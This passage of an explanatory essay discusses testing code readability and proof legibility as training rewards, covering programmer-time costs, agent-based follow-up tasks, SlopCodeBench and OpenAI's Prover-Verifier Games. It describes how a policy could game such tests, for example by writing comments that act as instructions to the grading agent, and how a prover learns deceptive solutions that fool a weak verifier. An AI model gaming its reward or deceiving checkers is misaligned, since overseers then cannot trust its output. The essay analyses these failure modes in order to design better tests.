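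The study doesn't settle whether AI-written code is maintainable, because it used 2025 assistants, people worked alongside them, and the tasks covered one application. The researchers also leave the effects of excess code and of developers' reduced understanding to future work. But the design measures the benefit to the next programmer, which is what a readability reward is supposed to improve. A docstring, for example, is useful only if it provides that benefit.

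Such a trial would take far too much programmer time to use as a reward. A run with 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks produces 160,000 programs, and testing each one for an hour would take about 80 working years. The results would also be noisy. If the standard deviation of programmers' completion times is half their average, detecting a 10% difference between two versions would take about 390 people per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The outputs in a GRPO group often differ by less than 10%.

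An agent could replace the programmer. By Raghavendra and colleagues' figures, having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a patch for a SWE-bench task cost about $0.64. At that price, one follow-up change to each of the 160,000 programs would cost around $100,000, about 35 times as much as their rubrics. Small functions and cheaper models would reduce the cost. A developer could also test only a sample of the outputs, or test the policy at a few points in the run.

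A follow-up task for `order_total` might raise the shipping fee. Hidden tests would fail if an agent changed only one of the two calculations in the tangled version, but they wouldn't detect an old fee left in the padded version's docstring.

A policy could also learn to exploit the test:

- If the follow-up tasks usually change a number, it could move every number into a settings table, including those that nobody will ever change.
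- If the score counts edited lines, it could put several statements on one line.
- If the same agent always makes the changes, the policy could write comments that work as instructions to that agent but mean little to a person.

Varied tasks that the policy can't predict would reduce the reward it gets from the first trick, and using several different agents would help with the last. The agents would also have to be weak enough to struggle, because an agent that can untangle any function would succeed equally often with good and bad code.

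SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark, extends the idea by having coding agents build on their own programs over successive tasks. This can expose problems with early design decisions that a single follow-up change may miss. It is a weaker test of whether a stranger could take over the code, because an agent may find its own habits easier to follow than other readers would.

For now, these tests are more practical as audits than as rewards. A developer could train one policy on a rubric and another on correctness tests alone, then ask programmers to modify code from both. The policies can't adapt to the audit during training because it doesn't affect their reward. But a developer who trains fifty policies and keeps the one with the best audit result is selecting for the audit's weaknesses as well as for maintainable code, so the final choice needs to be checked on new tasks and, preferably, with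 new programmers.

### Letting a weaker reader check an argument

For proofs, the counterpart is to test whether a less capable reader can tell a sound argument from a faulty one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built this test into training on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model learned to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept or incorrect ones that would fool it, depending on its assigned role. The researchers repeated the process so that the verifier kept learning from new attempts to fool it.

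As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. This is rare evidence that training against a weak model can make arguments easier for humans to check, but it also shows that the same training can produce more convincing errors.

The method includes deceptive solutions because a verifier that saw only correct ones could get every verdict right by accepting everything, and its approval would then be no evidence of clarity. A small model does the checking, so the method is also much cheaper than human review. But it requires a way to tell which solutions are correct. The problems had answers to compare against, whereas a written proof at research level usually has none. The Lean kernel could check correctness for formal proofs, although a reader's ability to spot errors matters less once the kernel has ruled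 them out.

A proof can be easy to check without explaining why the result holds. A policy rewarded for convincing a small model might prove the keypad result by listing the sixteen divisions, because the model could check them one at a time. The compression measure from ProofRank might discourage some of the repetition, but it wouldn't identify the idea the cases have in common. Asking the small model what happens in base eight would come closer to rewarding a proof that conveys that idea.
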